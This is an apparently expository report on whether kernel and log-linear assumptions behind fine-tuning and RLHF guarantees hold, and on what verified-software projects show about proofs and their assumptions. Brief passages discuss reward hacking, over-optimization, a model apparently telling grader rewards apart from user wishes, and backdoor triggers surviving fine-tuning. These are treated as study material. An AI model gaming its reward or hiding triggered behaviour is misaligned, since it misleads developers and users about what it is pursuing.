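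The kernel assumption is more plausible for fine-tuning, because a pretrained model may already be close to a good solution, so its weights need to move less. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi and colleagues (2023) extended the theory to networks that start from pretrained weights. They proved that fine-tuning can follow a fixed kernel under certain conditions, and found that the prompt matters a great deal. For example, asking the model to classify a movie review by filling in the blank in "It was ___" makes the task resemble pretraining. On some of the tasks they tested, the kernel described fine-tuning poorly.

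*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) splits the effect that a training step on one prompt has on the model's answer to another into several factors, including the kernel between the two prompts. For a single small step, this is a good approximation whether or not the kernel changes later. To explain longer training, the paper assumes only that the relative influence of examples on each other stays fairly stable. This assumption is easier to defend than a constant kernel and is enough to explain some surprising effects of fine-tuning, but it doesn't give a bound on the finished model.

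Whether fine-tuning changes features also depends on choices developers make before pretraining. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a very simple network in which each effective weight is built from products of two numbers. Depending on the size of the initial weights in each layer, fine-tuning can reuse pretrained features without changing them, refine them, or largely ignore them. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layers let the network reuse and refine features, which helps when the new task needs only some of what the model learned in pretraining. Initial weights also affected performance after fine-tuning in image classifiers and in small transformers that did arithmetic.

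Developers may therefore get better performance by leaving the kernel regime. Most of the evidence that the kernel assumptions hold comes from short fine-tuning on classification tasks, which is very different from a long reinforcement learning run that teaches a model to work as an agent.

### Making the assumption more nearly true

A developer can also change the training to fit the theory better. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights *θ₀*:

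*total loss = training loss + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²*

In this formula, *λ* is the strength of the penalty and not an eigenvalue. The penalty pulls the weights back harder the further they move, so the distance can't grow forever. If *E* is the model's error before fine-tuning and *S* limits how sensitive its outputs are to the weights, then after training for time *t*:

*‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ 2SE × (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ*

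This never exceeds 2*SE*/*λ*. Without the penalty, the corresponding limit is 2*SEt*, which keeps growing.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also bound the gap between the fine-tuned model's outputs and those of its linear approximation, but this result is weaker. The bound grows with training time even with the penalty, and no penalty is strong enough to bring it to zero. To use it, a developer would also need to know how sensitive both the outputs and their gradients are throughout a region around the starting weights, which is hard to determine for a large network.

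The experiments used RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million weights, and a method that freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. On one task, judging whether the tone of a sentence is positive or negative, the results included:

| Penalty strength | Distance moved | Gap to linear model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
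| 1 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

The penalty kept the model much closer to its starting point, as intended, but a weak penalty made the gap to the linear model larger than no penalty did. A strength of 10 reduced the distance moved by 87% and the gap by only 17%, with little loss of accuracy. A strength of 50 reduced the gap by 39% but lowered accuracy by more than two points. On a second task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, the strongest penalty reduced the gap by 28% and lowered accuracy by five points.

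A developer can make the assumption closer to true, but in these tests the model was still some way from linear. The approach remains attractive for safety cases because it changes the system to suit the proof, as engineers do when they choose a simpler design they can analyze.

The kernel was more useful for forecasting. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues calculated it from just 32 training examples before fine-tuning, then took the ratio of its largest to smallest eigenvalue, with a small constant added to both. When they trained the same parts of the model on four tasks, accuracy was higher on the tasks with lower ratios. With only four tasks, this could partly reflect how hard each task was. The ratio was less reliable for choosing which parts of the model to train on a given task.

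Any guarantee about fine-tuning also takes the pretrained model as its starting point. If pretraining has produced a hidden trigger or an unwanted goal, a proof that fine-tuning stays close to the original weights doesn't show that fine-tuning removes it, and may be a reason to expect it to survive.

### Bounds that need no width assumption

Another kind of theorem does not use the kernel. It bounds how much worse a model performs on new data than on its training data, and the bound is tighter when the model can be described in fewer bits.

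Suppose a developer picks one model before seeing the data and measures its error rate on *n* independent examples. By a standard inequality, the chance that its true error rate is more than *g* above the measured one is at most e^(−2*ng*²). A trained model is different, because training selects it for doing well on those examples. But if a description of *k* bits is enough to specify the model, there are at most 2ᵏ candidates. Multiplying the chance by 2ᵏ covers all of them at once. With probability at least 1 − *δ*:

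*true error ≤ training error + √((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)*

The derivation doesn't use the network's width, its kernel or how the developer trained it. But large models take a lot of bits to describe. With ten million independent documents, a model must fit into about 36 kilobytes to keep the last term below ten percentage points. A model the size of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, normally takes up about 250 megabytes.

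*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi et al., 2023) dealt with this by restricting training to a small random subset of the possible weight settings, so that a short list of numbers describes the result. The resulting bounds for a GPT-2-sized model were better than random guessing, though much weaker than the model's measured performance. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi et al., 2024) counted tokens instead of documents, which gives a far larger *n*, and obtained bounds for models with 70 billion weights. These bounds support a narrower claim, about predicting the next token after the passages that appear in the training text.

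For a safety case, compression bounds have a big advantage over kernel theorems because they apply to a network someone has trained and compressed. Their main assumption is that new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, so they don't cover an attacker who writes unusual prompts. They also limit only the average error rate. If the developer deploys the original model instead of the compressed one, the safety case also needs evidence that the two behave alike.

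### Measurements for a particular model

A developer who wants to use a kernel-based theorem can measure how far a particular training run departs from the theorem's assumptions. The most direct way is to compute the kernel on a sample of inputs at the start of training and at several later points. The kernel's smallest eigenvalue can't fall by more than the size of the change in the kernel, measured as the largest absolute eigenvalue of that change. If the change is smaller than the initial smallest eigenvalue, the argument for exponential decay still holds on those inputs.

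Real models may fail this test immediately. In Rahimi Afzal and colleagues' experiments, the smallest eigenvalue was almost always close to zero before fine-tuning, so nearly any change in the kernel would be too large. Training could still go well, because error patterns with tiny eigenvalues may not matter much, but a developer would need a different theorem to make use of that.

For claims about the finished model's behavior, it is better to train a linear copy alongside the real model and compare their outputs on the inputs that the safety claim is about. Close agreement on ordinary movie reviews would not show that the two models agree on a request for help with a weapon or on text containing a trigger.

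Training at several widths would help estimate the missing constant. If the gap between a network and its infinite-width limit shrinks as ln(*h*)/√*h*, it should fall by about 40% each time the width increases fourfold. If it doesn't shrink, the theory does not describe that model or training setup. This test suits networks that use the scaling NTK theory assumes. Under muP, the gap to the kernel prediction should persist at any width, because even infinitely wide networks learn features.

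Finally, the developer has to compare the gap with the margin the theorem certifies. If the worst permitted attack leaves a prediction 0.3 away from changing class, a gap of 0.05 is tolerable but a gap of 0.5 is not. For a poisoning certificate, the developer should measure the gap on poisoned datasets as well as on clean data, and search for the poisoned datasets that make it as large as possible, since an attacker who knew about the certificate would look for the same ones.

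## Whether log-linear assumptions hold in preference training

Preference training teaches a language model which responses people prefer. It usually starts from a reference model that can already follow instructions. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick one. The developer uses many such choices to fit a reward model, a network that scores responses, and then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses without moving too far from the reference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model's own probabilities to fit people's choices.

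Theorists have proved many bounds on how good the resulting model will be. The most concrete ones assume fixed features.

### Rewards, choices and policies

The Bradley-Terry model of human choice gives each response *a* to a prompt *x* a hidden reward *r(x, a)*. When people compare *a* with *b*:

*P(a beats b) = exp(r(x, a)) / (exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b)))*

Only the difference between the rewards matters. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%.

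A log-linear policy has the form:

*π(a | x) = exp(θ · φ(x, a)) / Z(x)*

Here *φ(x, a)* is a list of *d* fixed features, *θ* holds the trainable weights, and *Z(x)* makes the probabilities add up to one.

Training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty of 1/*η* times the KL divergence from the reference policy, which is the average of ln(*π*/*π_ref*) over the trained model's responses. At the optimum, *r* − (1/*η*) ln(*π*/*π_ref*) must be the same for every response, because otherwise shifting probability from one response to another would increase the objective. Rearranging gives *π* ∝ *π_ref* × exp(*ηr*). So if the reward is linear in some features and the reference policy is log-linear in them, the optimal policy is log-linear in them too.

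### Why frozen features make the last layer log-linear

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, *h*, which has 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 in GPT-3 (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Each token *w* has its own list *u_w* of the same length, and the model picks *w* next with probability proportional to exp(*u_w* · *h*). If the developer freezes everything below the last layer, *h* never changes for a given text. The exponent is then linear in the trainable weights, so the choice of each token is exactly log-linear. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the smallest GPT-2 has about 39 million such weights.

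Even in a frozen model, the policy over whole responses is not log-linear. A response's probability is a product of token probabilities, each with its own normalizer *Z* that depends on the earlier tokens and the weights. Some theorems treat a whole response as a single choice, so they don't describe this policy exactly.

If training also changes the lower layers, the exponent changes by:

*Δu · h + u · Δh + Δu · Δh*

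A log-linear theorem includes only the first term. The kernel regime is a weaker assumption because *h* can change, as long as the outputs stay close to linear in the weights.

Developers normally change the lower layers. According to Liu and colleagues, they usually build a reward model by replacing a pretrained model's output layer with one that produces a single score, then training the whole network. If the features stayed fixed, training the reward model would be logistic regression on the difference between two feature lists, which statisticians understand very well.

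### A bound for linear rewards

A typical theorem comes from Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*. Their method combines an existing set of comparisons with *T* new ones, which people make during training. The reward is a linear function of *d* known features, and a response's total reward lies between 0 and *R*. People choose according to Bradley-Terry, the set of policies the method can learn includes the best one, and no policy in the set strays too far from the reference model. If the method gives the old comparisons about as much weight as the new ones, then with high probability, ignoring logarithms:

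*J(best policy) − J(trained policy) ≤ c × R × e^(2R) × √(d × k / T)*

*J* is the average reward minus the penalty, *c* is an unspecified constant, and *k* is the number of directions in feature space that the old comparisons cover poorly. If they cover nothing, *k* equals *d*.

Suppose *c* is 1, there are 4,096 features, the old comparisons are useless, and the developer wants a gap of at most 10% of the reward range. The developer then needs about 92 billion new comparisons if *R* = 1, and about 8 × 10¹⁷ if *R* = 5. If the old comparisons instead cover all but 40 directions well, the figure for *R* = 1 falls to about 900 million.

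Under Bradley-Terry, a reward range of 1 means that people pick the best possible response over the worst possible one only 73% of the time. Most people would choose a correct answer over gibberish far more often, so a range of 5 is more realistic.

The exponential factor appears because comparisons that one response almost always wins reveal little about the size of the reward gap. A reward difference of 5 gives a 99.3% win rate and a difference of 6 gives 99.8%, so it takes many comparisons to tell them apart. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster et al., 2024) calls this dependence intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model. But comparisons between responses with similar rewards are more informative, so a developer who chooses the pairs well may avoid some of the extra comparisons.

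The gap does depend on *d* in the worst case. Bose and colleagues prove that for any method using *n* comparisons, all old or all new, there is a problem where the gap is at least proportional to *d*/√*n*. Holding that worst-case gap fixed therefore requires *n* to grow at least in proportion to *d*², which is about 17 million for 4,096 features, though real tasks may be easier.

*J* is also only an average, so a gap of 10% of the range, ignoring the penalty, could mean that one prompt in ten gets the worst possible response instead of the best.

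### What the theorem needs to be true

**The true reward is in the class.** This assumption, called realizability, means for a linear reward that some weighted sum of the chosen features equals the true reward for every prompt and response. Suppose the features record an answer's length and tone but not whether it is correct, and the longer answer is the correct one in 80% of the comparisons. If people always choose the correct answer, the reward model learns to give the longer answer a reward ln 4, or about 1.4, higher. More data of the same kind will only make that estimate more precise. Training then favors long answers whether or not they are correct.

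**The data cover what the trained policy will produce.** Coverage is often measured by dividing the policy's probability of producing a response by the data source's probability of producing it, and taking the largest such ratio over all responses. If the policy gives an answer 10% of the time and the data source gives it once in a million, the ratio for that answer is 100,000.

For rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty keeps the best policy from making any response more than *e^η* times as likely as the reference model does. This limit is about 2.7 at *η* = 1, 20 at *η* = 3 and 485 million at *η* = 20.

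Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, argue that the usual coverage conditions rarely hold when there are many features. They prove a bound that doesn't grow with the number of features, *d*, under a weaker condition, in which the features left uncovered shrink quickly as the number of prompts increases. But they assume the learner sees true rewards instead of comparisons. They also assume the possible responses to a prompt have linearly independent features, so there can't be more responses than features. GPT-3 violates this second assumption, because it has 12,288 features and about 50,000 options for the first token alone.

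One log-linear assumption is that people choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, which implies that odds multiply. If *A* beats *B* two times in three, and *B* beats *C* two times in three, the odds are 2 to 1 in each case, so *A* must beat *C* at 4 to 1, or 80% of the time. Suppose instead that three equal groups of raters rank the responses *ABC*, *BCA* and *CAB*. *A* still beats *B* and *B* still beats *C* two times in three, but *A* beats *C* only one time in three, so no reward function can reproduce these choices.

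### What a weaker penalty costs

A theorem can avoid the Bradley-Terry assumption by giving every pair of responses its own win probability. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. They study how well a policy performs when it is trained on the best-fitting estimate of these probabilities, without added caution about uncertain responses. The trained policy must perform well against any opposing policy. As before, 1/*η* is the weight of the penalty, so a larger *η* lets the model move further from the reference.

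Suppose there are *N* candidate preference models and one of them is true. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the trained policy is within *ε* of optimal if the number of existing comparisons is at least:

*8η(e^(2η) + 4η²e^(8η)) × C × ln(N/δ) / ε*

*C* measures how well the data cover the reference model's responses. If people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the factor before *C* is only 6*η* × e^(2*η*+1). The table assumes perfect coverage (*C* = 1), a million candidates, *δ* = 5% and *ε* = 0.1.

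| *η* | Factor, any preferences | Comparisons | Factor, Bradley-Terry | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95,000 | 16 million | 120 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 2.3 × 10⁹ | 3.8 × 10¹¹ | 1,800 | 300,000 |
| 3 | 2.3 × 10¹³ | 3.8 × 10¹⁵ | 20,000 | 3.3 million |

Most of the growth in the second column comes from one loose step in the proof. The strongest opponent depends on the true win probabilities, so the proof must bound how much this opponent changes if the estimates are slightly wrong. Wu and colleagues bound the change in each response's weight and the change in the total weight separately. This introduces a factor of *e^η* several times, and they then square the result.

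A tighter argument follows the opponent's probabilities as the estimates move in a straight line to the true values:

1. Let *Δ(b)* be the error in the estimated win probability against response *b*. The opponent's probabilities change in total by at most 2*η* times the average of |*Δ*| under the policies along the way.
2. Those policies and the trained policy all stay within a factor of *e^η* of the reference. The total change is therefore at most 2*ηe^(2η)* times the average error on pairs of reference responses.
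3. Win probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so this change can move one by at most half as much, *ηe^(2η)* times the average error. The original step gives 2*ηe^(4η)*.

With this step, the theorem's factor becomes 8*η*(e^(2*η*) + *η*²e^(4*η*)). This is about 500 at *η* = 1. At *η* = 3 it is about 35 million, 650,000 times smaller than the published factor.

Simulations also suggest that the published constants are pessimistic. Wu and colleagues tested the online version of their method, which collects comparisons during training, on a toy problem with six possible responses. It converged at *η* = 1, 2 and 3, although the constant in the online proof is about 2 × 10¹⁴ at *η* = 3. A toy problem may be much easier than the worst case, and they say it is unclear whether the extra dependence on *η* is fundamental.

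Some exponential growth does occur, at least with standard methods. Xie and colleagues construct a problem with two responses and a reference model that rarely gives the better one. For *η* above about 11.5, DPO with fresh comparisons can fail for as many as ½e^(*η*/8) rounds, because it may never see the better response. That is about six rounds at *η* = 20 and about 134,000 at *η* = 100. Their method adds a bonus for trying responses the reference model rarely gives, and its bound is not exponential in *η*, though it is still exponential in *R*.

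The figures of 95,000 and 2 × 10¹³ therefore mostly reflect a loose proof. The real difficulty is finding good responses that the reference model rarely produces.

### Theorems against over-optimization

A model over-optimizes when training raises its reward model scores while the real quality of its responses falls. This often begins with unusual responses that the preference comparisons barely cover. By chance, the reward model scores some of these too high, and training makes them more common.

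Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO*, counter this with pessimism. Among reward models that fit the comparisons about equally well, their method favors one that promises the best policy little improvement over the responses people chose. In practice, this adds a term to DPO that raises the probability of those responses. Other terms handle wrong labels and penalize length. With *N* comparisons, Chen and colleagues prove that the gap to the best policy is at most:

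*(G² + 1)(3 + e^R) × √((S + 5 ln(M/δ)) / N)*

*G* measures how poor the coverage is. *S* is the total amount of label noise, and *M* is the number of reward models needed to approximate the whole class to within 1/*N*.

The theorem doesn't explicitly assume log-linear policies, but it requires a convex class of rewards, meaning that the average of any two reward functions in the class is also in it. Linear rewards on fixed features satisfy this, but a neural network with changing features generally doesn't. The class of all possible reward functions is convex too, but then ln(*M*) grows with the number of possible prompts and responses, which makes the bound useless.

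For a linear reward with 4,096 features, *R* = 1, *G* = 1 and clean labels, the formula requires about six billion comparisons for a gap of 0.1. Chen and colleagues' main experiments used a dataset of about 7,000. At that size the formula gives a gap of about 60, even though rewards range only from 0 to 1.

The experiments trained a model with about seven billion weights and compared its responses with those of an older GPT-4 model. The scores are win rates, adjusted for length:

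| Method | Original labels | 25% of labels flipped | New comparisons during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 6.29% | 6.03% | 6.58% |
| Over-optimization term only | 5.50% | 5.92% | 6.23% |
| All three terms | 7.61% | 6.50% | 7.87% |

In the last column, the over-optimization term has the opposite sign and encourages exploration. Used alone, the term scored below standard DPO in all three settings. The benchmark has only 805 prompts, so differences of a point or less could be chance. The full method also outperformed standard DPO on four of five math and reasoning tests, but did worse on the hardest set of science questions.

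These results test the method but not the theorem's assumptions. Chen and colleagues don't report coverage, whether the reward class could contain the true reward, or whether scores and real quality diverged during training.

The theorem gives no useful bound for the test with flipped labels. A flipped label counts as noise equal to twice the reward difference between the two responses, so if a quarter of all labels are wrong, *S* grows in proportion to *N*. With an average difference of 0.5 and *R* = 1, the bound never falls below about 2.9, however many comparisons the developer collects.

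Bose and colleagues' experiment has the opposite limitation, because its central assumption was true by construction. They used a log-linear policy with 100 features from a frozen network and generated the choices from a reward that was linear in those features. Their method beat the alternatives under these conditions.

### Reward hacking and the wrong reward

Pessimism helps with a reward model's errors on responses that the data barely cover, but does little about its errors on responses that the data cover well. In the earlier example, the comparisons include many long answers, so a pessimistic method would lower their scores very little.

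The "true reward" in these theorems is whatever explains people's choices. If raters like confident mistakes, the true reward favors confidence, and the theorem guarantees a model that pleases raters. If "true reward" instead means what the developer wants, realizability fails here and the theorem doesn't apply.

Length is a well-documented case. Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which standard preference training led models to favor long but possibly low-quality responses. Their method lets the reward model keep a bias toward length and then subtracts a penalty for each token. This fix works only because researchers already knew about the bias and can count tokens, so the same approach can't correct a flaw they haven't noticed.

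The mixed evidence on reward-seeking from OpenAI's o3 and Olmo 3 raises the more worrying possibility that a model can distinguish what its grader rewards from what its users want. If it can, a high score is weak evidence that it is pursuing the intended goal.

Li and colleagues warn that using their guarantees in safety-critical areas without accounting for a misspecified reward could lead people to underestimate alignment errors. The same warning applies to the other bounds here, since they all assume that the class contains the truth.

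### What a developer could measure

The original and trained models both give a probability for any response, so a developer can calculate part of the coverage exactly by taking the ratio of the two probabilities for each of the trained model's responses. Small shifts in token probabilities multiply, so if the trained model favors each token by an average of 5%, a 500-token response becomes tens of billions of times as likely as before. With ratios that large, a useful guarantee would have to rely on coverage of features instead of whole responses.

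The developer can measure how much information the comparisons contain about a new pair of responses by computing the matrix *Λ*, the average of *vvᵀ* over all comparisons, where *v* is the difference between the two responses' features. If *vᵀΛ⁻¹v* is large for the new pair's *v*, the comparisons contain little information about which response is better. The largest values matter more than the average because training may favor the responses that produce them. A small value is reassuring only if the features capture what matters.

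A developer can easily detect feature drift by running the same texts through the model before and after training and comparing the features. Deciding how much drift is too much is harder. The developer could train a second copy with frozen features on the same comparisons and see how often the two reward models disagree about which response is better. If they often disagree on the trained policy's outputs, a log-linear bound describes the wrong model. If the frozen version performs well enough, the developer could deploy it instead, which would make at least this assumption true.

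The most informative check is probably the reward model's error on the trained policy's outputs. Accuracy on held-out comparisons from the original dataset can stay high even as the policy learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates. The developer should collect new human comparisons of the policy's outputs at several points in training, including pairs where the reward model strongly favors one response. If the reward model predicts a 90% win rate but people prefer the favored response only 60% of the time, the policy has learned to exploit a weakness in the reward model. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error is at most about five percentage points, which is small enough to detect that gap.

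These comparisons won't reveal mistakes that the raters share with the reward model. For some pairs, the developer needs judges with more time, expertise or tools, who can run the code or look up the sources. If these judges often overrule the ordinary raters, more comparisons from the ordinary raters won't fix the reward.

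## What verified software shows about proofs and their assumptions

Kernel and log-linear theorems are too new to safety cases to have a track record, but verified software has one. Engineers have proved that an operating system kernel, a compiler and several other complex programs meet precise specifications, and other researchers have tried hard to break some of them. Most of the failures they found came from false assumptions about whatever surrounded the verified code.

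### A kernel and a compiler

seL4 is an operating system kernel, the core program that manages memory and keeps other programs apart. (It has nothing to do with the kernels of NTK theory.) Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, put its size at about 8,700 lines of C. Verifying it took about 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). That is roughly two lines of code per working day.

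The original proof, which Klein (2009) describes, shows that the C code does what its specification says. It assumes that the compiler, the assembly code, the startup code, the cache management and the hardware are all correct. On some processors, the developers no longer have to trust the compiler, because automatic tools check its output against the C code. They publish the remaining assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

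| Assumption | Details |
|---|---|
| The assembly code is correct | About 340 lines on ARM processors, which people review by hand |
| The startup code leaves the kernel in a valid state | About 1,200 lines; the developers partly verified an earlier version |
| The hardware follows its specification | Nobody has tampered with it, and it runs within its operating conditions |
| Managing the processor's caches doesn't affect the kernel's behavior | True if the assembly code does it correctly |
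| Other devices don't overwrite the kernel's memory | Drivers for devices with direct memory access need their own verification |
| Memory behaves normally while the kernel runs | The developers proved conditions for this, but no checker can confirm that they thought of them all |
| The model includes every channel through which information can leak | Known to be false |

The last assumption matters for the proof that secrets don't leak from one program to another (confidentiality). The model covers places where the kernel stores data but leaves out timing, so a program might learn a secret by measuring how long an operation takes, and the proof would still be valid. The developers therefore claim confidentiality only for the channels in the model. Their other proofs, including the one that the code meets its specification, don't need this assumption.

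seL4's developers also warn that some properties hold only on certain processors and configurations, and that users may expect things of the kernel that nobody has proved. They advise anyone who is worried about the proof to worry about the assumptions instead.

Tests of CompCert, a verified C compiler, support that advice. A compiler translates source code into machine code, and CompCert comes with a proof that its translation preserves what the program does. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code for some valid program without warning.

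CompCert had six of these silent errors in its unverified front end, which prepares the source code for the verified part. One of them made a compiled program treat −1 as greater than 1. Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction has room for only a 16-bit number, but the model left out this limit, so CompCert tried to use −44,432, which doesn't fit. The assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected such numbers, as the developers had assumed it would.

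In about six years of processor time, Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code bugs in the middle part of CompCert, although they found them there in every other compiler they tested. Csmith's random programs mainly test this part of a compiler, so the result is good evidence for the proof, but the programs contained no floating-point numbers, recursion or function pointers. Partly because of the front-end bugs, CompCert's main developer extended the verified part to cover more of the front end.

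### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data and have to stay consistent even if some of them crash or messages go missing. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs:

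| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that sends and receives messages | 5 | A duplicated message overwrote newer data |
| Unverified code that saves data to disk | 3 | A crash at the wrong moment lost data |
| Limits on message size and memory | 3 | A server crashed because another had fallen too far behind |
| Specification | 2 | A check looked at the wrong variable, so it always passed |
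| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The first three rows make up what Fonseca and colleagues call the shim layer, which connects the verified program to the network, the disk and the rest of the machine. The shim layer, the specification and the auxiliary tools typically came to only a few hundred lines of code. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim bugs.

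Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. When Fonseca and colleagues reported the resulting bugs, the developers replied that the guarantee holds if the network has the properties in their model. That is true, but anyone who ran Chapar on an ordinary network could still get old data back. The developers' reply is the same defense as "safety modulo assumptions" for self-driving cars.

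One crash came from code that Verdi's tools had generated from the verified program. The code used more memory the further another server fell behind, and it ran out of memory after that server had missed about 500,000 requests. The crash shows that even the verified part of a program can fail in ways its specification leaves out, since the proof did not cover memory use.

The tool bugs could have done more damage because they could have let other bugs go undetected. If the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool misinterpreted the verifier's output and accepted any program, even one that asserted something false. IronFleet also came with incompatible library files that made the prover crash. The serious tool bugs were all in code around the verifier's core, such as the code that reads the verifier's output or handles errors.

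Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for errors in the verified protocols. They also reviewed a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each. They caution against comparing totals, since the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users, and three prototypes are a small sample. Still, the proofs seem to have prevented a kind of error that experienced programmers keep making. A verified component can violate its specification only if the programmer makes a mistake and a matching flaw in the specification or the tools hides it.

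To catch such bugs, they wrote a toolkit that tests the assumptions by duplicating and reordering messages, interrupting disk writes and returning false errors from the operating system. Together with checks of the specification and the verifier, it detects 13 of the 16 bugs without having to test the verified code.

Negative testing involves breaking a program on purpose to see whether the proof still goes through. Researchers tested IronFleet this way by changing seven lines to disable the code that stops a server from carrying out the same request twice. The program still passed verification because the specification had never required this protection. The researchers had expected the guarantee to include it, but the developers said they already knew it didn't and hadn't considered it part of the property they had proved.

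More recent projects use similar methods. *Keel* (2026) presents a verified proof checker that runs inside the Linux kernel. Its developers ran it on about 64 million corrupted proofs without a crash. They note that such testing can't strengthen the proof, but it does test the proof's assumption that a real compiler and real memory behave as modeled.

### What a proof may replace in aviation

Aviation has rules for how much a proof counts. DO-178C, the certification standard for airborne software, came out in 2011 with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333. The supplement applies only if a developer uses formal analysis in place of some testing. According to *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (Joyce, 2011), the result must be "at least as good as" the conventional approach.

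The conventional approach already had a good record. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that nobody had attributed a death to software that failed to implement its requirements since the previous version of the standard appeared in 1992. But projects could spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development. Airbus and Dassault Aviation, whose engineers helped write the article, found proof cost-effective, largely because they could easily repeat it after each change to the code.

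Airbus replaced some unit tests, which check one small function at a time, with proofs for parts of the critical software on the A380, A350 and A400M. An engineer writes a contract for each function, stating what must be true of its inputs and what will then be true of its outputs. A tool then tries to prove that the code satisfies the contract for every permitted input. Dassault experimented with proofs that its flight control software keeps working when inputs are abnormal. Its engineers had previously argued this by hand because tests were expensive and inconclusive.

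Before a proof can replace a test, the developer has to establish several things:

- The method is sound, which means that it never declares a property true when it is false. AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards* quotes DO-333 as refusing to count any other method as formal analysis.
- All assumptions are "known, understood, and justified". A typical one is the range of values that a sensor can produce.
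- The requirements are complete, so that they specify an output for every input condition.
- The code has no unintended connections between inputs and outputs, and no parts that serve no requirement.
- What the developer proved about the source code also holds for the machine code that will fly.

The conditions about assumptions, complete requirements and unintended code replace the check on which parts of the code the tests have run, since that check makes sense only for tests. The last point matters because proof tools often work on source code, while the aircraft runs the compiler's output. Airbus analyzes that output to make sure the compiler has preserved each property.

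Proofs haven't replaced tests of the whole system. Airbus still needs tests because it writes its high-level requirements in ordinary language and so can't prove that the software meets them. It also uses integration tests to check timing and anything that depends on the hardware. An article in Military Embedded Systems describes running integration tests with the contracts compiled into the program and again without them. Any difference in the outputs would suggest that compiling the contracts had changed the program.

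### When proofs become cheap

In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries were all part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of random inputs. Each test uses a harness, a small program that passes the input to the library. Claude turned each test into a theorem that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the harness ends normally, without memory errors or failed assertions (*Pre-QED*, 2026). Random testing could never establish this, because there are about 10⁴⁸ possible inputs of just 20 bytes.

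*Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Claude's no-crash proofs cover 239 fuzz-test harnesses. They total about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed. A proof checker called Rocq verifies the proofs, so nobody has to read them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that this makes proof writing an ideal job for language models. If the model makes something up, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

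This took much less work than the 20 person-years for seL4, but Claude proved much less about each library. The seL4 proof covers all the behavior in the kernel's specification. Claude's proofs rule out crashes and memory errors, so a library that returned a wrong answer would still pass unless the harness contained an assertion to catch it. The proofs don't cover functions that no harness calls. *Pre-QED* questions whether programs written for random testing are a good basis for verification.

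The proofs also depend on a model of Linux and of RISC-V, a relatively simple processor design. They cover only single-threaded programs that include all their own library code. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, notes that x86 processors are harder to model but far more common in practice. Compiling the same library for x86 produces different machine code, which Claude's proofs don't cover. Leip's team has since published a proof for a complete x86 program.

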